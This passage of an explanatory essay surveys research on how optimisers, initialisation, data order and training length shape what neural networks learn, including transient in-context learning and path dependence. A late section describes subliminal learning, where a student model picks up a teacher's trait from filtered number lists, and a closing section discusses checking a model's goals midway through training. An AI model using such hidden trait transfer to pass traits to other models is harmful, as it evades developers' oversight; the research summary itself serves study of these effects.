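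The trend would also have to continue well beyond 600 images, and then reverse the lead, to match what Yang and colleagues found. Their networks had continuous weights and learned other tasks, and either difference might matter as much as the amount of data. Pakman and colleagues stress that binary networks of this size differ from the ones people normally train. The effect of width is also unclear. Typical networks improved with width in nearly all of Pakman and colleagues' comparisons, but hardly at all in Peleg and Hein's.

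On present evidence, the sampling premise is a fair first approximation for some small classifiers and clearly wrong for others. The departures from it are large enough to change the behaviour of interest, and they are not all in the same direction.

### Whether the volume hypothesis is a tautology

Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a network generalises well depends on which new inputs we test it on, so the training data alone do not determine which regions count as good. They argue that the volume hypothesis is therefore either ill-defined or tautological, and that it follows from simplicity bias, a well-defined property of the architecture and the distribution of its parameters.

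Simplicity bias is itself a claim about volume, because a function's probability under random parameters is its share of the volume. It also lets us predict which functions will have a large share before anyone measures them. The claim that good solutions fill most of the space doesn't let us do this, and it would be false for a task whose correct solution is complicated. Simplicity bias is therefore the better starting point for a general theory of why networks generalise.

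The objection doesn't refute the measured version of the hypothesis. For a fixed set of test inputs, the share of networks fitting the training data that also answer the test inputs correctly is a definite number, and experiments can show that it is small. With 30 training images, the typical binary network got more than two thirds of the test digits wrong. The sampling premise is not a tautology either, because a bias in random networks doesn't determine which network an optimiser will reach.

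The worry about definitions mostly disappears for a specific behaviour such as reliance on word overlap, because the behaviour consists of particular answers to particular sentence pairs. We can say what share of the networks that fit the training data give those answers without deciding whether the answers are good. Simplicity bias might predict this share if we had a measure of complexity that could compare reliance on word overlap with reliance on word order.

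### From test accuracy to particular behaviours

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. McCoy's classifiers had nearly identical accuracy on such examples and differed only on pairs with subject and object swapped. A volume estimate that sorted them by that accuracy would have grouped them all together, so we cannot tell from the experiments on the volume hypothesis whether the overlap region is larger.

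The Wang–Landau method could address this if researchers measured accuracy on swapped pairs instead of ordinary test accuracy. They could then estimate what share of the networks that fit the training data rely on word order. Comparing that share with the share of training runs that produce such networks would test both premises for this behaviour. The network would have to be tiny, because the method took weeks for fewer than 200,000 binary weights. McCoy's classifiers would also be unsuitable because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

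One experiment does more than compare test accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two groups of networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. One group came from sampling high-entropy states, and the other from training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. Both groups appeared to generalise well, so their test accuracy alone would have suggested that training had found a typical solution. But after both groups were made to memorise new, noisy data, the high-entropy networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 per cent.

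## How the optimiser and the length of training change the outcome

Both groups of networks in *The Grokked Illusion* had learned the same task, so good performance on that task can't explain why one group withstood later training better. Many parameter settings have the same low loss, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, partly determines which of them a run reaches. An optimiser's tendency to reach some low-loss solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

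### The loss that gradient descent follows in practice

With infinitely small steps, the parameters θ would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, moving at every moment with velocity −∇L. A Taylor expansion gives their position after a time η, up to terms in η³:

θ − η∇L + ½η²H∇L

where H is the Hessian. A single step of gradient descent leads to θ − η∇L instead. It misses the smooth path by ½η²H∇L because it uses the gradient at its starting point for the whole step, while the gradient along the smooth path keeps changing.

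Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for another smooth path that does pass through the points gradient descent reaches. This method is called backward error analysis. If we add a correction ηf to the velocity, the position after time η shifts by η²f. To cancel the miss, f must be −½H∇L, which equals −¼ times the gradient of ‖∇L‖², the squared length of the loss gradient. The corrected path is therefore gradient flow on a modified loss:

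L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

Gradient descent with moderate steps acts like a smooth descent on the loss plus a steepness penalty that grows with the step size. For the network vwx, the modified loss is L × (1 + ½η(v² + w²)). Since v² + w² is also the curvature on the valley floor, the penalty bends the path towards flatter solutions. Barrett and Dherin trained this network and found that larger steps led to a point on the floor with smaller parameters.

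In this network we can also calculate the effect exactly. Each step multiplies v² − w² by

1 − η²(1 − vw)²

When the steps are tiny, this factor is so close to 1 that v² − w² keeps its initial value. With η = 0.1, the first step from (0.5, 1) multiplies v² − w² by 0.9975. It stops changing once vw = 1, because the gradient is then zero.

In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses the gradient of one batch, so the penalty applies to that batch's gradient, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) explains. The average squared length of a batch gradient is the squared length of the full gradient plus a variance. For batches of b examples the average penalty is therefore about

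(η/4)(‖∇L‖² + V/b)

where V measures how much the gradients of individual examples disagree. Small batches increase the pressure towards settings where the examples agree. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) carries out the backward error analysis for this case.

Weight decay adds a penalty of (κ/2)‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of that parameter's recent gradients, so its correction also depends on this scaling. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends the analysis to Adam and RMSProp, an older optimiser of the same type.

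Large steps could affect training in other ways, so Barrett and Dherin also added the steepness penalty to the loss explicitly, which let them strengthen it without increasing the step size. This improved the test accuracy of an image classifier, which supports their view that the penalty itself helps. But the penalty cannot move training out of a poor local minimum, because every minimum of the original loss is also a minimum of the modified loss.

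### Why large steps cannot settle in sharp valleys

Backward error analysis works only while the steps are small compared with the features of the landscape. In a valley with loss ½hx², where h is the curvature, one step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is below 2, x shrinks towards zero, but if ηh is above 2, each step lands further up the opposite wall. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 2/η.

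Suppose the network vwx starts at (v, w) = (3, 0.3) with η = 0.25, so the limit on curvature is 8. With tiny steps it would end at a nearby solution with curvature 9.1. With η = 0.25 it swings back and forth across that solution by growing amounts, and the loss climbs from 0.005 to about 0.4 in twelve steps. The swings also reduce v² − w², which moves the network to a flatter part of the valley. It settles near (2.55, 0.39), where the curvature is about 6.7.

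Lawrence Wang and Stephen Roberts found something similar in larger networks, according to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*. Instabilities during training rotate the directions of greatest curvature, which guides the network towards flatter regions.

The step size can overturn a prediction based on where runs start. In the landscape with the ridge at 8, the trench is ten times narrower than the broad floor, so if both have parabolic bottoms, its curvature is 100 times greater. Runs can then settle on the floor but not in the trench across a hundredfold range of step sizes, even though 80 per cent of them start on the trench's side of the ridge. The limit of 2/η on curvature also prevents runs from settling at the extremely sharp copies of a solution that Dinh and colleagues constructed by rescaling, at least for plain gradient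 descent.

### How long the start continues to matter

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result of training depends on the size of the initial weights. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They drew the initial weights at random and multiplied them by a scale between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a standard choice. The main experiment covered every combination of 25 scales, five optimisers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each, or 6,250 networks. Every run made 300 passes through the training data (epochs), with a step size that began at 0.001 and shrank on a fixed schedule.

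For each run, they tested the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They averaged test accuracy over the seeds at each scale and defined initialisation memory as the gap between the highest and lowest averages. A training recipe "forgets" its initialisation if this gap is small.

With plain stochastic gradient descent and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale of initial weights to 58.6 per cent at the largest, although average training accuracy was about 99.5 per cent or higher at every scale. Test accuracy varied little between seeds at a given scale, with a standard deviation below one point at both extremes. A team that used one of these extremes and varied only the seed would therefore have found a reliable accuracy without seeing how much it depended on the scale.

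Training for longer with the same optimiser didn't help. After 5,000 epochs the gap was still about 26 points, although this check used only one seed at each of five scales. With Adam, the gap after the usual 300 epochs was only 4.3 points at batch size 128, and at batch size 16 it was 1.6, compared with 22.8 for stochastic gradient descent. Networks with different initial scales also ended with weights of similar size under Adam, whereas under stochastic gradient descent larger initial weights led to larger final ones.

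Stochastic gradient descent can forget too. Das and colleagues tested a standard tuned recipe that combined a step size of 0.1, momentum (which carries over part of each step to the next), weight decay and random alterations of the images. At batch size 128, it gave 94.2 per cent accuracy and a gap of 0.0 points, though they tested it only at scales 0.1 and 2.5. The recipe changes several things at once, so a separate set of runs gives better evidence about the cause. In those runs, a step size of 0.01 with a strong L2 penalty, which has the same form as weight decay here, reduced the gap to 0.3 points.

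Some of this memory may be an effect of step size. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the activity in each layer, so multiplying a normalised layer's weights by 25 barely changes its output. But it makes the layer's gradient 25 times smaller, so at the same learning rate each step is 625 times smaller relative to the weights. A run with large initial weights therefore resembles a run with much smaller steps. If so, the large gap still shows that the start matters, but it doesn't show that the network begins with a different function.

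### Three clocks of forgetting

Das and colleagues argue that the number of epochs is the wrong unit for measuring forgetting. They propose three clocks, each of which adds up over all the steps of a run:

- for stochastic gradient descent, the sum of η²/b;
- for weight decay or an L2 penalty, the sum of κη;
- for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, the sum of η.

These effects can be traced in the network vwx, where v² − w² depends on where a run started. Finite steps reduce v² − w² only in proportion to η², and the part of this reduction that comes from batch noise is proportional to 1/b. Weight decay shrinks both parameters at every step, which multiplies v² − w² by e^(−2κη) each time, so about 14 per cent of it is left when the second clock reaches 1. Adam scales the steps for v and w differently, so v² − w² changes in proportion to η rather than η².

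If the first clock is right, runs with different step sizes, batch sizes and lengths should lose their memory at about the same reading. The table compares the available runs of plain stochastic gradient descent without weight decay. As in Das and colleagues' arithmetic, the clock readings do not account for the shrinking step size.

| Batch size | Step size | Epochs | Clock | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
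| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The gap almost always falls as the clock reading rises, and most of the drop comes between readings of about 1 and 5. Several rows use a single seed, and the networks in the last row reached only 91 per cent training accuracy, so they are not fully comparable with the others. The second clock shows a similar threshold. At batch size 128 and step size 0.01, the gap was 17.4 points at a reading of 0.94 and 0.9 points at 4.7.

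The clocks are only a rough guide. Das and colleagues present them as an organising principle, not a theorem about real networks. In the network vwx, v² − w² stops changing once the loss reaches zero, but the first clock keeps advancing. This may be why 5,000 epochs at batch size 16 reduced the gap by less than a point, although that clock advanced from 0.047 to 0.78.

The argument for Adam is also incomplete, because Adam could change v² − w² without erasing it. When gradients are steady, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, which in this network would preserve v − w. A run from (0.5, 1) would then end near (0.78, 1.28), where v² − w² is larger than it would be under gradient flow. The evidence that Adam erases this difference comes mainly from the experiments.

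Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from training, not from the random initial network. Their results count against the sampling premise of the volume argument, since a 26-point effect of the recipe is inconsistent with that premise. But even their worst networks were right far more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, and all the networks were variants of ResNet, so the experiments can't show that the architecture's own bias is unimportant.

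An explanation based on the loss landscape is therefore incomplete until it specifies the optimiser, step size, batch size, weight decay and length of training. It also has to include the distribution of initial weights, unless training removes their influence on the outcome. If that influence remains, the ten classifiers might divide differently with larger initial weights. Even if the gap in average accuracy between initial scales is 0.0 points, individual answers may still depend on the scale.

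### In-context learning that fades

Some behaviours appear during training and later vanish, so what a network has learned also depends on when training stops. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the input, without any change to the parameters. Singh, Chan and colleagues studied it with handwritten characters in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023). Each input contained eight labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight belonged to the same class as the unlabelled character. A transformer could label that character by finding a match among the eight and copying its label. But every class kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could also memorise the labels in its weights.

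To separate these strategies, the researchers tested the transformers on inputs with randomly assigned labels of 0 or 1, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy rose well above chance and later declined, even though the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so it did not show the decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

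Greater depth didn't prevent the decline. More classes slowed it, and an L2 penalty of the right strength removed it for the length of the experiments. Singh and colleagues used only two seeds per setting, but saw no qualitative difference between them. These transformers would appear to reliably learn in context if training stopped at the peak, but to reliably fail to do so if it continued much longer.

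Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, attribute a similar change to a shifting balance between loss and complexity. Their transformers received a series of points with noisy values and had to predict each value from the earlier ones. A hidden list of eight coefficients, called a task, determined the values in each series, and the researchers drew each task from a fixed set of M tasks.

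There are two good ways to make these predictions. The general solution, ridge regression, estimates the coefficients from the points and works for any task. The specialised solution compares the points with the M tasks from training and averages those tasks, giving more weight to those that fit better. It has a lower training loss for any finite M, but fails on new tasks.

The transformers trained on very few tasks went straight to the specialised solution. Those trained on 362 or more tasks reached the general solution and stayed there. Those trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached the general solution and then left it for the specialised one, so their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

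We would expect this pattern from the free-energy formula, in which a simple region has more weight at first and a more accurate one takes over later. With more tasks, the specialised solution has to store more, so its learning coefficient should rise, while its advantage in loss shrinks. Both changes delay the switch to the more accurate region. In the earlier example with learning coefficients of 5 and 15, the accurate region took over at about 9,100 examples. If its advantage in loss were ten times smaller, it would take over at about 117,000.

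Carroll and colleagues checked the premises by estimating learning coefficients in fully trained transformers. The estimate for the specialised solution rose with M and overtook the estimate for the general solution at about the point where the detour began. These estimates could have come out the other way round, so they add evidence beyond the original result. But above 32 tasks, the estimate for the specialised solution unexpectedly stopped rising, perhaps because the transformers only partly implemented that solution.

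The free-energy formula also describes the effect of a growing number of examples, whereas the experiment follows a growing number of training steps. According to the formula, the general solution should always eventually be replaced, but with 362 or more tasks it never was. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the runs may have been too short, that the transformers may have been too small, or that training may differ from Bayesian sampling, but they leave the question open.

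### Whether the fading needs a history

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) returned to the character task with a smaller, two-layer transformer and found that a hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning. The transformer memorises each class's label during training, then finds that label in the input and copies it. When the labels of the two example characters were swapped, the transformer at first gave the swapped label, as in-context learning would, but later in training it gave the memorised label, as the hybrid would.

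Both strategies use the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it to the output, but they differ in the first layer. During in-context learning, the first layer's attention heads, which move information between positions, link each label to the character before it. Later they attend to the label itself. When the researchers replaced the second layer in earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, the transformers behaved almost as before, except in checkpoints from the very beginning of training.

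Because the strategies share a layer, they help each other as well as compete. Transformers trained on data that only in-context learning could solve were stuck for a long time, but they learned quickly when given the second layer from a finished hybrid network. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when a rival strategy was available. Comparing the loss and size of the two final regions doesn't predict this, because the effect depends on the path training takes. Training on the original data builds a part that both strategies need.

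To test the role of history more directly, Singh and colleagues first trained transformers on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched them to the original data at different checkpoints. In-context learning appeared temporarily if the switch came early, but never appeared if it came late. The transformers ended up using the hybrid strategy in both cases, so an equilibrium explanation can account for the end state, but whether in-context learning appears along the way depends on what the transformer has already learned.

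They also built a small mathematical model of two mechanisms that share some parameters and compete for others. One is learned faster, but the other reaches a lower loss. Gradient descent on this model reproduces the rise and fall of the faster mechanism. Since the model consists of a loss function and a starting point, the shape of a landscape can explain how competing circuits rise and fall during training, if we consider the routes across it as well as the size of the regions where they end.

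In the model, the quicker mechanism persists if it can reach as low a loss as the slower one. In the character task, in-context learning required matching two different drawings of the same character, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching example identical to the unlabelled character. In-context learning then persisted in both the small transformer and a 12-layer one.

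This result fits both explanations, because a simpler solution with equal loss would also keep its advantage under the free-energy formula. The balance of loss and complexity can explain why in-context learning comes first only if it is the simpler strategy, whereas the shared-circuits explanation requires only that it be quicker to build. Estimating the learning coefficients of both strategies in the character task would be a useful test. If in-context learning had the higher coefficient, the balance of loss and complexity could not explain why it appears first.

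## When small changes in training change the behaviour learned

The transformers in the character task were path-dependent, or sensitive to the details of training, in the temporary appearance of in-context learning but not in their final strategy. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* accordingly treats path dependence as a group of separate properties. The paper suggests that these properties go together, but acknowledges that this is unproven.

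### The strands of path-dependence

The properties that matter most for a geometric explanation are:

- variation between runs: how much the finished models differ when only the seed changes;
- sensitivity to set-up: how much they differ when, for instance, two laboratories follow the same general recipe but implement the details differently;
- distinct clusters: whether differing models fall into a few separate types or spread over a continuous range;
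- stability of clusters: whether a run that has entered a cluster returns to it after a small push;
- predictive power of the half-trained model: how well we can forecast the final behaviour by pausing midway and inspecting the network;
- survival of circuits: whether the parts that form early still do their work in the finished network, or later parts replace them.

The essay also discusses whether we can tell which of two solutions is more likely by inspecting only the solutions. The free-energy formula implies that we can, because the formula depends only on a region's loss and learning coefficient. But when circuits help each other form, as in the character task, we may have to work through the order in which training builds them.

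Two features are enough to show that these properties can come apart. Suppose feature A counts shared words, feature B tracks word order, and each of the ten classifiers relies on one of them. Training could go in any of these ways:

| Halfway through training | At the end | Do the finished runs agree? | Does the midpoint predict the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten use A | All ten use A | Yes | Yes |
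| Five use A, five use B | The same five use A, the others B | No | Yes |
| Five use A, five use B | All ten use B | Yes | No |
| All ten use A | Five use A, five use B | No | No |

The essay distinguishes consistency between runs, which is agreement among finished runs, from consistency over time, which is agreement between a run's midpoint and its end. If path-dependence were a single scale, a training process could gain one kind of consistency only by losing the other. Runs that split early and stay split would be at the high end, and runs that converge late would be at the low end. The essay leaves open whether real training follows this pattern. The table shows that the definitions don't require it, so only experiments can settle the question.

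A geometric explanation of the finished networks requires only that different training runs produce consistent results, so it can be correct even if every network changes completely in the second half of training.

### Copying a run partway through

The copying test that Frankle and colleagues used for linearly connected basins also shows when training settles an outcome. A network becomes stable to noise at the step from which copies of it, trained further with different noise, end with no error barrier between them. Besides the ResNets, they tested two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and Inception-v3. VGG-16 became stable after 1.5 per cent of training and Inception-v3 after 16 per cent. VGG-16 needed fewer than three passes through the data, and ResNet-20 needed about five. The timing can depend on which images are used to measure the error. When error was measured on its training images,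 Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the steps tested.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), ran the same test on several small image classifiers and found that the first two to three epochs determined the final linearly connected basin. At various points in training, they also replaced the network with a linear approximation, which fixes how the outputs respond to each parameter, and trained only that from then on. An approximation taken after three or four epochs outperformed one taken at initialisation by a factor of three, and one taken between 15 and 45 per cent of the way through training did as well as the full network. The basin is therefore determined at about the time when the network is acquiring many of its useful features, although the timing does not show that one causes the other.

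In these experiments, new noise affects the copies at every step after the split. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single disturbance. They changed the weights of one copy slightly, then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies end with a loss barrier between them, but the same change later in training was not.

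The network vwx shows how such a small change can matter. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.499) has v + w = 0.001 and ends near (1, 1). One that starts at (0.5, −0.501) has v + w = −0.001 and ends near (−1, −1). The straight line between these solutions passes through the origin, where the loss is ½. With η = 0.1, v + w grows from 0.001 to about 0.13 in the first 50 steps, so by then changing one weight by 0.002 can't send the run into the other valley. But the network returns its input unchanged in both valleys, so the change in starting point affects the learned parameters but not the behaviour.

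In this example, v + w grows exponentially near the pass, but Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth in either the distance or the barrier between their copies of real networks. Using wider networks, using shallower networks and gradually increasing the step size at the start of training all improved stability, but no combination removed the instability near initialisation. Pre-trained networks withstood changes orders of magnitude larger, though how much larger depended on the task. More pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

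These results refute the claim that nearly all runs from one initialisation reach the same linearly connected basin, but they leave open a geometric explanation of accuracy. Frankle's ResNet-20 networks averaged 91.7 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three initialisations, even though the line between two copies trained from the same initialisation passes through networks that do no better than guessing. If all the basins hold equally accurate networks, a run's accuracy doesn't depend on which one it enters.

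Barriers can accompany differences in accuracy in networks with most of their weights removed. Frankle and colleagues trained networks, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. These pruned networks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable to noise. With the standard recipe, a ResNet-20 that kept 16.8 per cent of its weights was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. In some settings, we can therefore learn something about behaviour from the stability test, but we have to measure the behaviour separately to know which settings those are.

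### Basins with different behaviour

Juneja and colleagues measured the convexity gap between each pair of McCoy's 100 sentence-pair classifiers. This gap is the highest barrier on any part of the straight line between two networks. A clustering algorithm used the gaps to divide the networks into groups of 88 and 12. On ordinary sentence pairs, the larger group's accuracy averaged 84.4 per cent and the smaller group's 83.9 per cent. On pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but does not follow from it, the averages were 30.1 and 9.6 per cent.

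Even the larger group scored below the 50 per cent that guessing would give on these pairs, so word overlap misled it more often than not. Its networks are sensitive to syntax only compared with those in the smaller group. The boundary between the groups is also gradual, and networks near it behaved in an intermediate way. Still, a network's position relative to the two groups accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the overlap pairs, compared with about 6 per cent for its sharpness.

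Training runs also seem to stay in the basin they enter. Juneja and colleagues trained another 100 classifiers to recognise duplicate questions, and compared checkpoints at 15,000 steps, at 25,000 steps and at the end, after 34,110. Some networks in the smaller cluster that lay near the boundary drifted towards the larger one, while networks near the centre of either cluster moved further in. For most of these runs, the network's cluster partway through training therefore predicted its cluster at the end.

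Unlike the two valleys of the vwx network, the text classifiers' basins are probably not mirror images. Juneja and colleagues looked for a reordering of hidden units that would align the networks better and found none, although they may have missed some. But they did find a curved path of nearly constant loss between a network in one basin and a network in the other. Both basins therefore belong to one connected low-loss region, and being in that region can't explain how a network treats overlap pairs.

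The networks along the curved path mostly did badly on overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues infer that gradient descent finds the better networks even though the low-loss region contains many worse ones. That would count against the sampling premise of the volume argument, but a single curve is weak evidence about volumes in a space with over 100 million dimensions.

These results refute the simplest geometric explanation, in which one basin attracts nearly every run and all the networks in it treat swapped words alike. The remaining geometric question is how likely a run is to enter each basin. For runs that start from BERT, the odds are about seven to one in favour of the larger basin, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 20 per cent for the smaller one's share. If a run ends in a basin that had probability p, the landscape leaves log₂(1/p) bits unexplained, which is about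 0.2 bits for the larger basin and about 3 bits for the smaller. Fully explaining these odds would still leave much of the variation among networks in the larger basin unexplained, since their accuracy on the overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11 points.

How often small changes in training change the behaviour learned depends on the task. Among 48 classifiers trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, loss barriers separated only one from the rest. That classifier did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, so the rare outcome isn't always worse.

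The clusters and barriers also depend on where training starts. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, with slightly different settings. Classifiers built on it did much better on overlap pairs and formed no clear clusters. Training BERT's new classifying layer on its own before the rest of the network also reduced the barriers. More pre-training does not seem to make fine-tuning less path-dependent in every case, since Kwok and colleagues found that it can reduce stability.

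### Seeds in language-model pre-training

The BERT classifiers shared one pre-training run, but PolyPythias (van der Wal et al.) varied the pre-training seed. It measured how closely each run's multiple-choice answers agreed with those of a reference run of the same size, and how closely the run's answers at each checkpoint agreed with that run's final answers. On both scales, 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

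| Step | Agreement with the reference run | Agreement with the run's own final answers |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | about 0.7 | about 0.5 |
| About 10,000 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | stays near 0.5 | rises until the end |

From step 10,000 onwards, each run's answers became more consistent over time, while agreement between runs stayed level. The high agreement at step 1,000 probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong default answers.

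Although the answers differed, the runs developed in a very similar order. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a statistical model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states based on properties of the parameters, such as their average size and spread. In the models with 160 million parameters, all ten seeds entered the last state at around step 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1,600 steps. Changing only the seed therefore does not test a very wide range of training paths. If all these models share some behaviour, the landscape may make it robust, or the runs may share it because they all went through the same stages. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to disturb the stages.

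The two runs with unusually low accuracy stopped following the sequence of states common to the other runs long before their scores fell. Any geometric explanation of final accuracy excludes these two, so it covers only eight of the ten runs at the largest model size. Explaining individual answers would require deriving the probability of each answer to each question from the loss landscape, which nobody has done.

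### The order of the examples

In PolyPythias the order of the data was always random. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, compared random and structured orders on modular arithmetic with numbers that wrap around at 9,973. The networks trained on 0.3 per cent of all possible problems and saw the same examples equally often. With two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, they reached 99.5 per cent test accuracy after 487 and 659 epochs. One of these fixed orders followed a regular pattern and the other was random. When the data was reshuffled every epoch, test accuracy was 0.30 per cent after 5,000 epochs. A fourth order, designed to work against the task, prevented learning.

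Order can matter because each step changes the point at which training calculates the next gradient. If a network trains on batch A and then on batch B, its parameters end, to second order in the step size, at

θ − η(∇L_A + ∇L_B) + η²H_B∇L_A

where H_B is the Hessian of the loss on B. Training on B first replaces the last term with η²H_A∇L_B. The product of a Hessian and a gradient also produces the steepness penalty in gradient descent. A single term of this kind is small, but if 10,000 of them point in the same direction, their sum is 10,000 times as large as one. If they point in random directions, it is only about 100 times as large. LeDoux proposes that fixed orders keep the terms aligned, and that fresh shuffling makes them mostly cancel.

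The initialisation mattered much less than the order of the training data. The networks that generalised represented numbers by waves of several frequencies. The lowest frequency corresponded to the structure of the order and was the same for every seed tested. The experiment therefore refutes any explanation based only on the loss over the whole training set, which does not depend on the order. But the definition of a basin of attraction allows the order to count as part of the training rule, and if it does, an equilibrium explanation still works for each order.

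Fresh random shuffles might never produce the successful outcome, much as random initialisations almost never produced the unusual boundary in the earlier exchange about deliberate nudges. But this change was less contrived, since a programmer could keep reusing one random order by forgetting to reshuffle. The evidence is a preprint by one independent researcher about one artificial task. The effect may not carry over to models such as Pythia, which see most of their data only once, so no order repeats.

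### Traits that pass between related models

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers prompt a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat.

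Cloud and colleagues found that traits did not transfer between models with independent initialisations. They explain that a student with the same initial parameters as the teacher moves in a similar direction to the teacher when it imitates the teacher's outputs. The network ax₁ + bx₂ can illustrate this. Let both models start at (a, b) = (0.3, −0.1), and let the trait be an output of 0.7 for the input (1, 0). Learning the trait changes only a, so the teacher moves to (0.7, −0.1). The student is trained only to match the teacher's output for (1, 1), which is 0.6. This changes a and b equally, so the student ends at (0.5, 0.1), and its output for (1, 0) rises from 0.3 to 0.5, halfway to the teacher's. A student that starts at (0.5, 0.7) must lower its output for (1, 1), so it ends at (0.2, 0.4), and its output for (1, 0) falls from 0.5 to 0.2, further from the teacher's.

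More generally, suppose that the teacher has moved by a small vector Δ from the shared start, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on the student's training inputs. For squared error, the student's first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ. Its inner product with Δ is the squared length of JΔ, which is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that this does not guarantee that the directions stay aligned once the student has moved.

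*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) connects the need for a shared start with Frankle's experiments. On this account, a trait can pass through number lists only if both models have the same internal links between animals and patterns of digits, and training on similar data would not give the same links to models that start far apart. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied these conditions separately and reports transfer between models that differ in initialisation, data order, training text, size or architecture. A shared initialisation may make transfer easier but is apparently not necessary. Similar training may therefore produce some of the same links from different starts, which is closer to what a geometric explanation would predict.

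Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small addition to each, whose rank limits how many independent directions it can use. Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After it was trained as the student of a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. Fine-tuning all the weights produced no transfer. Removing the standard system prompt from the test reduced the share at rank 32 to 12.9 per cent. The seed used to generate the number lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

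Changing the rank changes which parameters training can reach, so students with different ranks train on different landscapes. A geometric explanation can therefore hold for any one rank even if the results depend strongly on rank. But that dependence means the explanation has to specify the fine-tuning method, the number lists and the prompt, and a result for one combination may not hold for another. If a shared starting point turns out to matter for some pairs of models, the explanation also has to be limited to students that start near the teacher, rather than covering all students with the same architecture.

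### Checking a model halfway through training

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* considers these questions because they affect alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Some checks may work only while a model is fairly simple. For example, developers might be able to identify the goals of a half-trained model but not those of the more capable finished one. The early check is useful only if its result stays true until the end of training.

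The essay argues that high path-dependence would help here, because properties a model has at the midpoint would tend to persist and early corrections would last. With low path-dependence, new circuits could replace the ones the developers had checked, and late training could undo a correction made midway. But low path-dependence is better for consistency between laboratories. If small differences in training hardly matter, a safety result from one laboratory is good evidence about a similar model elsewhere. If they matter a lot, another laboratory would have to copy the procedure almost exactly.

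How early a check is reliable seems to depend on the behaviour. In Juneja's experiment with duplicate questions, many networks had settled in their cluster by 44 per cent of training. Gaps in the training loss also predicted how the sentence-pair classifiers would treat overlap pairs, so developers might detect a strategy without a special test set, but they would need to compare several runs. By contrast, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to reliably predict a run's final accuracy from its sequence of states. In the character task, checking the transformer at the peak of in-context learning would have given the wrong answer about its final behaviour.

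Developers could measure reliability directly by repeating the rest of training several times from the checkpoint they tested, then running the same test on each resulting model. Even if all ten out of ten copies kept the behaviour, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate at which training loses it would be 26 per cent. The copies would also have to go through the same kinds of training as the real model. For example, copies trained on freshly shuffled data would not show the effect of a fixed data order.

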